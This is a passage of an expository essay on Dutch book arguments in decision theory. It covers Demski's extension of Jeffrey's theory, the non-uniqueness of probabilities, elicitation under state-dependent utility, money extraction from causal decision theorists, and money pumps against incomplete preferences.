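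Demski values a prospect (A, m, c) by adding V(A), the money m and the value of each contract. His formula values a contract [B, n] at n × Pr(B), whatever prospect the agent holds. This is a mistake, because an agent who holds the prospect takes A to be true, and A may settle whether B is true.

Suppose she holds a wet day and the contract [wet, $1]. The contract is certain to pay, but by the formula she values it at only 50 cents, so she accepts the bookmaker's offer of 60 cents for it. When he tests whether the day is wet, she has 60 cents instead of the dollar the contract would have paid. This Dutch book works against any agent who considers at least one proposition possible but not certain, so the formula fails for almost everyone.

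The value of the contract should be n × Pr(B given A). In the example, the probability of a wet day given a wet day is 1, so the contract is worth a dollar. Joyce adopts a similar principle in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, where an axiom called Conditional Certainty requires an agent who supposes that something is true to treat it as certain. The corrected formula is

V′(A, m, c) = V(A) + m + the sum of n × Pr(B given A) over the contracts [B, n] in c.

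The agent picks the prospects with the highest V′ from any finite menu. We measure money in the number system that contains the values of V and Pr, so every price is exact. Without money or contracts, V′ equals V, so the extension is conservative. Adding the same sum of money to every option raises every V′ equally, and a contract adds the same amount to V′ whatever money or other contracts the agent holds. The conditions on small and large charges hold because, on a finite menu, the gaps between different values of V′ are positive sums of money.

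Under the corrected formula, the value of a prospect equals the average value of its possible results after any tests, weighted by their probabilities. The law guarantees this equality for the proposition. The equality also holds for contracts, because the probability of B is the average of its probabilities given each test result. A contract that pays is replaced by cash of the same value, and a contract is worth nothing once a test rules out its payment.

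For example, undecided weather with the contract [wet, $1] is worth 50 cents. If the day is wet, the agent has a wet day and a dollar, together worth $0. If it is dry, she has a dry day, worth $1 under the law. The average is 50 cents.

Now suppose a bookmaker had a book against this agent. She never accepts a trade that lowers V′, so the prospect she holds before the tests is worth at least as much as her starting prospect. There are two cases:

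- If both prospects contain the same proposition, each test result has the same probability with or without the trades. Because this is a book, she does no better in any case and worse in at least one. Every case has a positive probability, so her prospect must have been worth less on average than the one she started with, which is a contradiction.
- If the propositions differ, regret means that each result is no better than anything the starting prospect could have become. So no result is worth more than the starting prospect, which is an average of those possibilities. In the case she strictly regrets, the result is worth less than that average. Her prospect was therefore worth less than the starting prospect, which is again a contradiction.

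### A sound ranking with a faulty extension

Together, the two theorems show that the original preferences have a coherent extension exactly when some V and Pr, with values in some ordered field, obey the law and the probability axioms, with Pr positive for every proposition that could be true and V highest for the propositions the agent would choose. We needn't know V or Pr in advance, and more than one pair may fit.

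The agent who valued a dry day at 50 cents passes this test, even though a bookmaker could exploit her. The law gives these values for every proposition in her algebra:

| Proposition | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 1/4 | $2 |
| Dry | 1/2 | $1 |
| Cloudy | 1/4 | $0 |
| Sunny or wet | 3/4 | $0 |
| ⊤ | 1 | $0 |
| Cloudy or wet | 3/4 | −$0.67 |
| Wet | 1/2 | −$1 |

Changing the value of a dry day from $1 to 50 cents doesn't change the ranking, because a dry day still falls between a sunny day and a cloudy one. Her preferences were fine before money was added, since she can keep them all and avoid the book by valuing a dry day at $1. To find a fault in the original preferences, a bookmaker needs a book against every way of extending them to money and contracts.

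### A ranking with no coherent extension

Some rankings can't be fixed this way. Suppose an agent will win exactly one of four raffle prizes: an apple, a banana, a cake or a dishcloth. She is indifferent between the apple and the banana, and likes the cake more and the dishcloth less. She is also indifferent between "apple or cake" and "banana or cake", but prefers "apple or dishcloth" to "banana or dishcloth".

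Write v for the value she gives to each piece of fruit. By the law,

V(apple or cake) − v = (V(cake) − v) × Pr(cake)/(Pr(apple) + Pr(cake)).

The formula for "banana or cake" is the same, with Pr(banana) in place of Pr(apple). The cake is better than the fruit, so she can be indifferent between "apple or cake" and "banana or cake" only if the apple and the banana are equally probable. But she prefers "apple or dishcloth" to "banana or dishcloth", which makes sense only if the apple is more probable than the banana, leaving less chance of a dishcloth. No probabilities fit both comparisons, so her preferences have no coherent extension.

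To see how she loses, suppose she prices a $1 contract on each prize at 25 cents. She values each piece of fruit at $0, the cake at $1 and the dishcloth at −$1. Under the law, "apple or dishcloth" and "banana or dishcloth" should each be worth −50 cents to her, but she has to value one more highly than the other. Suppose she values "apple or dishcloth" at −30 cents.

The bookmaker starts her with undecided prizes and the contracts [apple or dishcloth, 30¢] and [cake, −$1]. She prices them at 15 − 25 = −10 cents. He offers her the banana instead for 5 cents, and she accepts. He then tests for "apple or dishcloth", the banana and the cake. She has a banana and has lost 5 cents. If she had kept the contracts, any of the three results would have been worth 0 to her.

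If she priced the contracts on the apple and the banana differently, her prices would break the law for "apple or cake" or "banana or cake" instead, and he could make a book there. No change to her prices removes the problem unless she changes her original ranking.

### Why averaging isn't enough

Transitivity and averaging alone don't rule out the raffle ranking. We can check this with a method from Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*. We assign each prize a function of x that rises from negative to positive, then rank each proposition by the x at which its prizes' functions sum to zero. The function is x − 1 for the cake, x for the banana and x + 1 for the dishcloth. The apple's function is x when x is positive or zero and 2x when x is negative.

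| Proposition | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|
| Cake | 1 |
| Apple or cake | 1/2 |
| Banana or cake | 1/2 |
| Apple, banana or cake | 1/3 |
| Apple | 0 |
| Banana | 0 |
| Apple, banana or dishcloth | −1/4 |
| Apple or dishcloth | −1/3 |
| Banana or dishcloth | −1/2 |
| Dishcloth | −1 |

The remaining propositions are all at 0. Because every function rises with x, the zero of a sum lies between the zeros of its parts, so the ranking satisfies averaging. In effect, the apple has twice as much weight as the banana when the alternative is a dishcloth, but the same weight when the alternative is a cake. Bolker considers rankings that satisfy only averaging to be too general for decision theory.

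Jeffrey and Bolker excluded rankings like this with the impartiality axiom. As Broome states it for ties, if "A or C" and "B or C" are equally good for one C that is better or worse than A and B, they must be equally good for every other C. The raffle ranking violates this because the two are equally good when C is the cake but not when C is the dishcloth.

Broome finds it unsatisfactory that we can explain the axiom only as a test of whether A and B are equally probable. The test works because the value of "A or C" is a weighted average, which is part of the theory that the axiom is supposed to help establish. He makes the same complaint about Savage's axiom that the choice of prize shouldn't affect which of two events an agent bets on.

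Impartiality follows from the law, so Demski doesn't have to assume it. But his proof replaces that assumption about the agent's original preferences with assumptions about money and contracts. It relies on contract independence, which no Dutch book can establish, and on contracts that the agent has to imagine.

*A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker 1967) interprets a theorem that derives utilities and probabilities from preferences in Jeffrey's theory. As Broome presents it, the theorem assumes that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that they satisfy averaging and impartiality. It also requires Jeffrey's endlessly divisible algebra.

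Averaging and impartiality aren't enough to rule out a Dutch book in the raffle, which has only four basic possibilities. Suppose we change the banana's function to 2x when x is positive and leave the others as they were. "Banana or cake" falls to 1/3, so the agent now prefers "apple or cake" to it. This preference implies that the apple is less probable than the banana, but her preference for "apple or dishcloth" still implies that it is more probable. Because "apple or cake" and "banana or cake" are no longer tied, she no longer violates impartiality as Broome states it, and she also satisfies averaging. But no probabilities fit her ranking, and every extension of it is open to a book.

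Demski's condition detects this fault because it applies to algebras of any size. He suspected that someone had already proved something similar. *Axiomatization of Jeffrey utilities* (1978) deals with necessary and sufficient conditions for Jeffrey utilities. It uses a number system that extends the reals and, like Demski's money, lacks the Archimedean property.

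## Deciding whether a price is a degree of belief

The agent in the weather example prices a $1 contract on a sunny day at 25 cents. She could price it at 50 cents instead, keep her original preferences, and still avoid every Dutch book. Demski defines her probability for sunshine as this price, so under his definition the same ranking of propositions is compatible with two different opinions about the weather.

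### Two extensions of one ranking

In the first extension, sunny, cloudy and wet days have probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and values of $2, $0 and −$1. In the second, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the values are $1, $0 and −$2. The law that links prices to values then gives:

| Proposition | Value in the first extension | Value in the second extension |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | $2 | $1 |
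| Sunny or cloudy | $1 | $0.67 |
| Cloudy | $0 | $0 |
| Sunny or wet | $0 | $0 |
| ⊤ | $0 | $0 |
| Cloudy or wet | −$0.67 | −$1 |
| Wet | −$1 | −$2 |

Both columns rank the seven propositions in the same order, with the same ties. Both satisfy the law, so by Demski's converse theorem each gives a coherent extension. The extensions differ only when the options include money or contracts. If the agent must choose between a sunny day and $1.50 with the weather undecided, it takes the sunny day under the first extension and the money under the second.

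Sunshine is less probable but worth more in the first extension than in the second. In both extensions, its probability times its value is 50 cents, and the same product for a wet day is −50 cents.

Bolker and Jeffrey described the general pattern. Starting from any Pr and V that fit a ranking, with V(⊤) = 0, we can choose a number c and set

Pr′(A) = Pr(A)(1 + cV(A))

V′(A) = V(A)/(1 + cV(A)),

as long as 1 + cV(A) is positive for every A that could be true. The second extension comes from the first with c = 1/2.

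We can check that the new pair works:

- Pr′(⊤) is still 1, because V(⊤) is 0.
- Pr′(A) equals Pr(A) + cPr(A)V(A). The first term adds up over exclusive propositions because Pr is a probability, and the second does because V obeys the law.
- Pr′(A)V′(A) equals Pr(A)V(A), so V′ obeys the law too.
- V′(A) − V′(B) equals V(A) − V(B) divided by (1 + cV(A))(1 + cV(B)), which is positive. The ranking therefore stays the same.

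In the weather example, c can be anything between −1/2 and 1, so the sunny contract can have any price between 0 and 75 cents. The price of the cloudy contract stays at 25 cents, because a cloudy day is exactly as good as undecided weather.

An algebra this small leaves even more freedom in choosing the probabilities. Any three positive probabilities that add up to 1 produce the ranking in the table if a sunny day is valued at $1 divided by its probability, a wet day at −$1 divided by its probability, and a cloudy day at $0. We therefore can't learn anything from her original preferences about how likely she thinks each kind of weather is.

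In Bolker's endlessly divisible algebra, the only freedom left is the transformation, together with a change in the unit of value. Setting c to 0.01 would give a negative probability to any proposition worth less than −$100, and setting it to −0.01 would do the same to any proposition worth more than $100. If values have neither an upper nor a lower limit, every c except zero gives some proposition a negative probability, so the transformation is ruled out.

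*Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* arrives at a version of Jeffrey's theory and has this same freedom. In its number system, values could exceed every ordinary sum and still allow an infinitesimal c, which would shift prices only by infinitesimal amounts.

Imaginary money doesn't supply the unlimited values, even though m can be as large or as negative as we like, because the money lies outside the algebra and the original preferences don't rank it. Each extension brings its own ranking of money. The original preferences fix the prices only if there is no limit to how good or how bad the agent's real outcomes can be, but an agent can rationally think that some outcome is the best possible.

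### Money that is worth more in some outcomes

Suppose the first extension gives the agent's real beliefs. We can still get the second extension's prices by supposing that a dollar is worth twice as much to her on a sunny day as on a cloudy one, and half as much on a wet day. These weights are the values of 1 + cV. A $1 contract on sunshine is then worth 1/4 × 2 = 0.5, and a dollar for certain is worth

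1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1,

so she prices the contract at 50 cents. The second extension's values fit this picture as well. A sunny day is worth two ordinary dollars, which is one sunny-day dollar. A wet day is as bad as losing one ordinary dollar, or two wet-day dollars.

A simpler case has only two possibilities. An agent believes A to degree 1/2, and a dollar is worth three times as much to her if A is true. Writing k(A) for the value of a dollar if A is true, her price for [A, $1] is

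Pr(A)k(A)/(Pr(A)k(A) + Pr(not-A)k(not-A)) = 1.5/(1.5 + 0.5),

or 75 cents. She prices [not-A, $1] at 25 cents. The two prices add up to a dollar, so no one can make a book with these contracts. Another agent who believes A to degree 3/4, and to whom a dollar is always worth the same, has exactly the same prices. No series of trades in contracts on A could tell the two apart.

Suppose the first of these agents doesn't otherwise care about A and ranks Demski's prospects by expected value. She is then indifferent between (A, 0, ∅) and (⊤, 0, ∅), but she prefers (A, $1, ∅) to (⊤, $1, ∅), because the dollar is worth 3 in the first and only 2 on average in the second. This violates the condition that adding the same sum to every option doesn't change her preferences.

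So Demski's conditions exclude her as described, but not her price. She can treat (A, $1, ∅) and (⊤, $1, ∅) as equally good, still price the contract at 75 cents, and meet every condition. It would then be natural to say that she believes A to degree 3/4, but nothing in her original preferences supports 3/4 over 1/2.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane illustrated the problem in 1990 with an agent who bets in two currencies. In a simplified version, a dollar will be worth either 100 yen or 150 yen tomorrow, when the agent will make and receive all payments. She sets a price of $5 on a contract that pays $10 if the rate is 100 yen, and the same price on one that pays $10 if it is 150 yen, which suggests that she finds the two rates equally likely.

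Suppose she is now offered ¥1,000 if the rate is 100. The contract would then pay the equivalent of $10, so it is worth $5 to her. A certain ¥600 is worth $6 at one rate and $4 at the other, which also averages $5. Her price in yen is therefore ¥600, and by the same reasoning she would pay ¥400 for ¥1,000 at the other rate. Read as degrees of belief, her dollar prices are 1/2 and 1/2, and her yen prices are 3/5 and 2/5. Both sets obey the laws of probability, and she has made no mistake. At most one of the currencies can have the same value to her at both rates, and perhaps neither does.

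*A Conflict Between Finite Additivity and Avoiding Dutch Book* (Cambridge University Press, online 2012) makes a related point about the theories of Savage and de Finetti. It argues that three claims can't all be true: that the standards of coherent belief follow from those of rational preference, that finitely additive probabilities are coherent, and that preferences can be acceptable even if no prize has the same value whatever happens. Demski's imaginary money is meant to be such a prize. Each of the two extensions of the weather ranking treats its own dollars as equally valuable on every kind of day, but treats the other's dollars as varying in value with the weather.

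### When the agent already has something at stake

An extra dollar of real money can be worth more to an agent in outcomes where she has less money. Suppose a farmer will have $100 if there is a drought and $300 if there isn't. Her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, and she thinks a drought is 50% likely. An extra dollar is worth about three times as much to her in a drought, so she prices [drought, $1] at almost exactly 75 cents.

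De Finetti's remedy for the diminishing value of money was to keep the stakes small, but this doesn't help her, because her price approaches 75% of the payoff as the payoff shrinks. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, therefore also required that the person's fortune, apart from the bets, be independent of the events in question.

Their fuller analysis appeared in 1988, and Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) reprinted it as *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*. It compares three ways of measuring an expert's belief: lotteries, scoring rules, and promissory notes (de Finetti's name for contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event occurs). The "no-stakes condition" holds if the expert has nothing else to gain or lose from the event.

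| | Lotteries | Scoring rules and promissory notes |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar is worth the same | Give the belief | Give the belief |
| Utility for money curves, no other stakes | Give the belief | Approach the belief as payoffs shrink to zero |
| Utility for money curves, other stakes | Can go wrong | Can go wrong |

Pricing contracts in Smith's lottery tickets doesn't make the farmer's price equal her degree of belief either. A $50 prize raises her utility by log 1.5 in a drought and by log 1.17 otherwise. A contract that gives her 100 tickets in a drought, and so guarantees her the prize in that case, is worth about 72 tickets to her, although she thinks the chance of a drought is 50%.

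Trading can create the same problem for someone who began with no stake. Kadane and colleagues report especially extreme results for a market at equilibrium, and an example with one trader shows how they might arise. She has $100 and logarithmic utility, and she believes A to degree 0.8. Anyone can buy or sell [A, $1] for 50 cents. She does best by buying 120 contracts, which leaves her with $160 if A is true and $40 if it is false.

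At that point she thinks A is four times as likely as not-A, but a dollar is worth four times as much to her if A is false. These cancel, so she values one more contract at 50 cents. A trader who believes A to degree 0.5 would have bought nothing and would also value it at 50 cents. Once everyone has traded as much as they want, they all value one more contract at the same price, however much their beliefs differ.

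Economists call such prices risk-neutral probabilities. They are the beliefs we would attribute to people if we assumed that every dollar was worth the same to them in every state. The decision theorist Robert Nau argued in 2001 that these are the only probabilities anyone can observe. De Finetti had denied that objective probability exists. Nau goes further and denies that there is a numerical measure of pure belief, separate from attitudes to money. He thinks statistics and economics can manage without one, because buying, selling and hedging depend only on the prices.

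Nau's position fits the Dutch book argument well, since a bookmaker cares about prices and not where they come from. It fits less well with other uses of belief. If a neighbour with no crops asks the farmer how likely a drought is, an answer of 75% would mislead him. She ought to say 50%, and presumably she can do so without consulting her prices. If Nau is right, that answer doesn't report a quantity that guides her choices.

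Imaginary money can't buy food or seed, so the farmer's reason for wanting dollars in a drought doesn't apply to it. We can stipulate that a unit of it is worth the same to her whatever the weather. But she has to know what she believes before she can set a price on that basis. The price then expresses a belief she already had, so the price can't be what makes that belief hers.

### Separating belief from value

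If an agent's preferences over propositions and money don't settle whether a price is a degree of belief, we need more information about the agent. Several theorists have proposed where to get it, but each proposal assumes something that de Finetti would have wanted to avoid.

One approach is to ask about hypothetical probabilities. The economists Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind developed a version in 1983. Suppose another farmer prices a small contract on drought at 60% of its payoff. We ask what she would pay if she knew that the chance of a drought was one half, and she answers 75%. Since the chances are even, a dollar must be worth three times as much to her in a drought as it is otherwise. Her actual price corresponds to odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Dividing by 3 gives odds of 0.5, so she believes in a drought to degree 1/3.

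The calculation is accurate only if her hypothetical answer is. She can't show this preference through an actual choice, because the chance of a drought isn't known to be one half. She must also assume that learning the chance wouldn't change how much she values money. It easily might, since a farmer who had expected an even chance of drought could have planted something else. The method resembles the "as if" reply to Jeffrey, in which the agent imagines options without changing the rest of her outlook.

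A different approach, pursued by Jacques Drèze in the 1980s and later by Karni, uses the agent's influence over events. If our farmer can irrigate, the trouble she takes depends on how much she wants to avoid losing her crop. If an insurance contract leaves her unwilling to make any effort to irrigate, then losing the crop and receiving the payment must be about as good to her as a harvest without the payment. If we find a second contract that has the same effect but gives her more money in both outcomes, we learn how much a dollar is worth to her in each.

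For example, suppose the second contract gives her $1 more if the crop fails and $3 more if it doesn't. If the values are still balanced, a dollar after a failed crop is worth three dollars after a good one. This method has the advantage of relying on real choices instead of questions about imaginary chances. But it needs events that the agent can affect, and it assumes that the unpleasantness of the work doesn't depend on how the harvest turns out. Most people can't affect the rain itself or tomorrow's exchange rate.

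Joyce supplements the agent's preferences with a ranking of propositions by how likely the agent thinks they are. If she thinks sunny and cloudy days are equally likely, then c must be 0 in the transformation of the first extension, because any other c changes the probability of a sunny day and leaves that of a cloudy day at 1/4. In Bolker's algebra, one such judgement about two propositions of different value would fix every probability. But belief is then no longer derived from preference, so a defender of the Dutch book argument who wanted to start from preferences alone has lost part of the original aim.

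Savage seemed to get a unique probability from preferences without adding money or contracts. His separation of states from consequences rules out the trade between probability and value that Bolker and Jeffrey allow, but only if we assume that a consequence has the same value in every state. The agent with dollars and yen shows that this is a substantial assumption, because we get one probability if we count sums in dollars as the consequences and another if we count sums in yen. *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making* (Samet and Schmeidler 2022) proposes a compromise between Savage's model and Jeffrey's.

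### Contracts that change what they are about

The problems so far have come from what the contract's payoff is worth to the agent. Offering a bet can also change the belief it is supposed to measure. Ramsey compared this to measuring an electric field by introducing a charge, which may disturb the field.

The effect is strongest when the contract concerns the agent's own behaviour. Suppose she will decide tomorrow whether to go for a walk. There is a 30% chance that she will be in the mood, in which case walking will be worth $2 more to her than staying in. Otherwise staying in will be worth $2 more.

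A contract [walk, $1] is too small to change her decision, so she values it at 30 cents, as we would expect. With [walk, $10], she will walk whatever her mood. The contract is worth the full $10 if she wanted to walk anyway and $8 if she didn't, so it is worth

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 8 = $8.60.

Anyone who reads her $8.60 price for [walk, $10] as a betting quotient will conclude that she thinks she is 86% likely to walk. By the same reasoning, she would pay $9.40 for [stay in, $10]. Her separate prices add up to $18 for a pair of contracts that is certain to pay $10.

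She is being reasonable, because once she holds the first contract, the second is worth only $1.40 to her. Together they pay $10 and leave her free to do as she likes. Small stakes work here, unlike in the farmer's case, but only because she has a clear preference on each kind of day. If she were nearly indifferent about walking, a few cents might get her to walk.

Some philosophers, including Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, conclude that people shouldn't assign probabilities to the acts they are deciding between. Demski can't accept this, because his game requires a positive price for every proposition that could be true, including "I go for a walk". He can stipulate, as before, that the imaginary contract has no effect on what she does, so that she values it at 30 cents on the dollar. But he must also stipulate that buying the contract gives her no evidence about whether it will pay. If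 she treats her decision to buy as such evidence, the contract's price before she buys it can differ from its value afterwards.

### A box that is probably empty

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a case of this kind. According to causal decision theory, an agent should judge an act by what it would cause, and shouldn't treat it as evidence about a state of the world that is already settled. By this reasoning, she should defect in a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who thinks as she does.

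In their example, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the agent may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what she would do and put $3 in each box that he predicted she wouldn't buy. Both of them think his predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box she buys has only a 25% chance of containing the money, so a purchase loses her

$1 − 0.25 × $3 = 25 cents

on average. Evidential decision theory therefore tells her to buy nothing.

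A causal decision theorist uses her probabilities from before the choice. Let p₁ and p₂ be her probabilities that the seller predicted she would buy the first box and the second box, and p₀ her probability that he predicted she would buy neither. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. She values that box at $1.50 or more, so she buys it, expecting to gain 50 cents or more. Once she has paid, she thinks the box is probably empty and values it at 75 cents.

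So she values the same box at $1.50 or more before buying it and at 75 cents afterwards. Each figure comes from a coherent set of beliefs, the first without the information that she bought the box and the second with it. Coherence doesn't determine which figure should govern the purchase. In Demski's game, "I buy the first box" is a proposition like any other, and its value under the law is −25 cents, below that of "I buy nothing". The causal decision theorist can agree that buying the first box would be worse news than buying nothing, but she still buys it.

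Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier choice to turn the average loss into a sure loss. The seller makes his prediction on Sunday, and the boxes go on sale on Tuesday. On Monday he offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The agent can't commit herself in advance, and she knows that she will buy a box on Tuesday if the sale goes ahead. On Monday she expects that purchase to lose 25 cents on average, so she pays the 20 cents, even though she could have kept her money by refusing both offers.

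A bookmaker isn't supposed to win by knowing more than the agent, so Oesterheld and Conitzer have a third person make the prediction and fill the boxes, which the seller never opens. Causal decision theorists can also say that a person may reasonably plan one thing and later do another once she has lost her influence over the outcome. But the prediction was fixed on Sunday, so she could not influence it on Monday any more than on Tuesday.

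The seller doesn't need 75% accuracy, which she might deny anyone could achieve. If he is right 55% of the time, he can put $2.10 in the box he expects her to leave. She thinks one of the boxes has at least an even chance of holding the money, so she values it at $1.05 or more and pays a dollar for it. On average, the box she buys contains about 95 cents. People are often predictable even when it puts them at a disadvantage. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it had lost after some 2.2 million rounds.

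*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) discusses Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if he expected the person choosing to leave a visible $1,000 behind. Neal argues that a real predictor could use statistical patterns in people's choices to predict well enough that causal and evidential decision theory would recommend different choices, and that people should then follow the causal theory and take both the box and the $1,000. He thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts. She then couldn't tell whether she was the simulation, so her choice might affect what went into the box.

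Neal's statistical patterns don't apply directly to the two boxes for sale. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist who learns that the predictor expects her to take both boxes still has reason to take both, but a buyer who recognises her own habit of picking the first box has a reason to pick the second. A seller would need patterns that persist even when the buyer tries to avoid them, as some evidently do in rock-paper-scissors.

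Tossing a coin would make her unpredictable, but causal decision theory doesn't require it and permits it only when the two boxes seem equally good. Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a seller who empties both boxes after seeing her toss a coin. Tossing then causes a loss, so she goes back to choosing without a coin.

The most substantial reply changes the beliefs she should use. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, thinks an option is rational only if it has the highest expected utility at the time of choice. When she is about to take the first box, she should expect it to be empty and the second to be full, so she can't rationally take the first. The same reasoning rules out taking the second. She also can't settle on buying nothing, because both boxes would then probably be full, so she should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how her indecision will end, whichever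 box she takes has at least an even chance of containing $3. She then makes at least 50 cents on average, does better than the evidential decision theorist who walks away, and has no reason to pay on Monday.

If the agent can foresee it, no choice is stable and neither is indecision. Schwarz finds it intuitive that buying nothing is still better than buying a box, though he could understand someone who said that the norms of rationality don't settle what to do. In that case it might be sensible for the agent to pay 20 cents on Monday to avoid a mistake she knows she is inclined to make. Schwarz doesn't think causal decision theory, as he understands it, permits the whole series of choices that leads to the loss.

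That answers the charge that the theory recommends a sure loss, but it offers little guidance to an agent whom others can predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer's example is a deterministic computer program whose code the seller has read, so it cannot rely on being unpredictably undecided. Intuition may favour buying neither box, but a causal decision theorist still needs a rule that recommends this, because once the program is about to buy nothing, it believes that both boxes are probably full.

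## Handling agents whose preferences have gaps

Suppose an agent will buy the contract [A, $1] for up to 30 cents and sell it for 60 cents or more. She doesn't prefer the contract to 45 cents or 45 cents to the contract, and she doesn't find them equally good. This gap makes her preferences incomplete. The agent with logarithmic utility also bought and sold at different prices, but only because each extra dollar was worth less to her. She could still compare every pair of options.

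### Why a single price needs completeness

If an agent's preferences are complete, every sum of money is worse than the contract, better than it, or equally good. If they are also transitive, every worse sum is below every better one, and the price is the point where the two groups meet. For the agent with the gap, the two groups are separated by a range of 30 cents instead of meeting at a point.

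Demski's rule for assigning surreal numbers would still produce a price. The first number that Conway's construction places between 0.3 and 0.6 is 1/2, so if Demski valued this contract first, its price would be 50 cents. But the agent doesn't consider the contract equal in value to 50 cents.

No other rule can represent her preferences with numbers either. As *When No Price Is Right* points out, any two numbers can be compared, so a ranking by numbers leaves no gaps. At best, we can find numbers that agree with the comparisons she makes, but they will also imply comparisons she doesn't make.

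In *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, Demski assumes completeness by requiring his choice function to always return at least one option, because "the agent has to make a choice". He notes that this assumption means he can't use a money pump to argue for completeness.

*There are no coherence theorems*, a forum essay on whether advanced AI systems must maximize expected utility, says that the need to choose is a bad argument for completeness. Someone who has to choose may pick arbitrarily without being indifferent. The essay's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the person choosing were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, her preferences have a gap.

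This test assumes transitivity. Without it, she could be indifferent between the album and the egg, and between the album and the egg with a dollar, but still prefer the egg with the dollar to the egg alone. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) derives the exact conditions under which such tests reveal incompleteness. It concludes that the tests needn't reveal any problem for rational choice, and that arguably they reveal one only if the preferences are complete.

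Demski's game has a rule that treats having no preference as being indifferent. Suppose the agent starts with the egg and a real dollar, both described in the proposition she holds. Her choice function lets her swap both for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. When she is willing to choose either option, the bookmaker decides, so he can make her do both swaps. She will then pay a small fee in imaginary money to get the dollar back. Demski's Dutch book for transitivity therefore works against her, but only because of that rule.

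### A money pump for completeness

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends completeness without treating gaps as ties. His agent knows in advance every offer she will face. Suppose she owns the egg. She can swap it for the album, and if she does, she can then give up the album and a dollar to get the egg back. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but if she makes both, she has paid a dollar for an egg she could have kept.

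Nothing forces her to make the second swap, so this is a weak trap so far. Gustafsson thinks that making both swaps is irrational and that the first is the mistake, because by the time of the second she can no longer keep the egg for free. He also thinks that whether the first swap is rational can't depend on what she actually does later, so she should refuse it even if she would have kept the album.

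He generalizes this into a rule of precaution. She should keep what she has if the alternative is a later choice between a worse version of it and something she doesn't prefer even to the worse version. The rule protects her from the two swaps but makes her lose money in a longer series of offers:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| First | Egg minus $1 | Second offer |
| Second | Egg minus $2 | Third offer |
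| Third | Album | Fourth offer |
| Fourth | Album minus $1 | Keeps the egg |

Suppose a dollar or two makes no difference to the gap between the egg and the album. She reasons backwards from the fourth offer, where she might choose either option. Declining the third offer could therefore leave her with the album minus a dollar, so she would take the album as a precaution. This means that at the second offer she is effectively choosing between the egg minus $2 and the album, and she might choose either. Declining the first offer could therefore cost her $2 instead of $1, and wouldn't get her anything she prefers to the egg minus $1. So she pays the dollar, although she could have kept the egg for free by declining all four.

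The obvious response is that she should decline them all. *There are no coherence theorems* proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. If she reaches the fourth offer, she has turned down the album, so she won't accept the album minus a dollar. If she reaches the second, she has turned down the egg minus $1, so she won't accept the egg minus $2. With this policy, she can decline safely without paying anyone.

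The essay also argues that this policy never makes her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can see ahead. Suppose she turned down X to reach a choice between Y and Z. The policy rules out Y only if she prefers X to Y, and ruling out Y goes against her preferences only if she prefers Y to Z. But then she prefers X to both, so she would have taken X.

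Gustafsson accepts that his argument for completeness fails if rationality requires an agent to keep to a plan whenever she doesn't prefer to abandon it. He doesn't think rationality requires this. At the fourth offer, her only reason for ruling out the album minus a dollar is that she could have had the album without losing the dollar. He regards that lost option as a sunk cost. He assumes that what is rational at any point depends only on the options she can still reach.

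This shows that it might be rational for her to abandon the policy. It doesn't show that she will, and an agent who keeps to the policy loses nothing. Gustafsson's rule makes her pay to avoid a mistake she can avoid without paying. If she can trust herself to follow the policy, the money pump gives her no reason to fill the gap. But her choice now depends on what she has turned down as well as what is available, which Demski's choice function doesn't allow.

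Some people doubt that such an agent still has gaps in any useful sense. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a commenter suggests that she picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though her preferences were complete. The reply is that picking the album once doesn't show that she prefers it to the egg, because she might pick the egg if she faced the same choice again.

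### A buying price and a selling price

We can also leave the gap unfilled and let her refuse to trade. In the same 1961 paper that proposed lottery tickets, Smith allowed people to have different odds for betting on a proposition and against it. Peter Walley developed this idea into a general theory in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). In his theory, an agent has a highest buying price and a lowest selling price for each contract, here 30 and 60 cents.

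The agent's buying price must not be above her selling price. If she bought at 60 cents and sold at 50, a bookmaker could sell her the contract, buy it back and keep 10 cents. With her actual prices, buying and then selling the contract earns her at least 30 cents.

Selling [A, $1] for 60 cents has the same effect as buying [not-A, $1] for 40 cents, and buying [A, $1] for 30 cents has the same effect as selling [not-A, $1] for 70 cents. She should therefore be willing to buy [not-A, $1] for 40 cents and sell it for 70. Her buying prices for the two contracts add up to only 70 cents, although together the contracts are certain to pay $1. A bookmaker can't exploit this, because she wants $1.30 to sell both.

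A Choquet agent who gives A a weight of 0.3 and not-A a weight of 0.4 has the same four prices but no gaps. On its own, [A, $1] is worth 30 cents to her, so she prefers 40 cents. If she already holds [not-A, $1], she prefers adding [A, $1] to adding 40 cents, because the two contracts together guarantee her a dollar, while [not-A, $1] and 40 cents are worth 80 cents to her. This reversal violates contract independence. The agent with the gap doesn't rank [A, $1] against 40 cents in either case, so she can satisfy contract independence even though her buying prices for A and not-A don't add up to $1.

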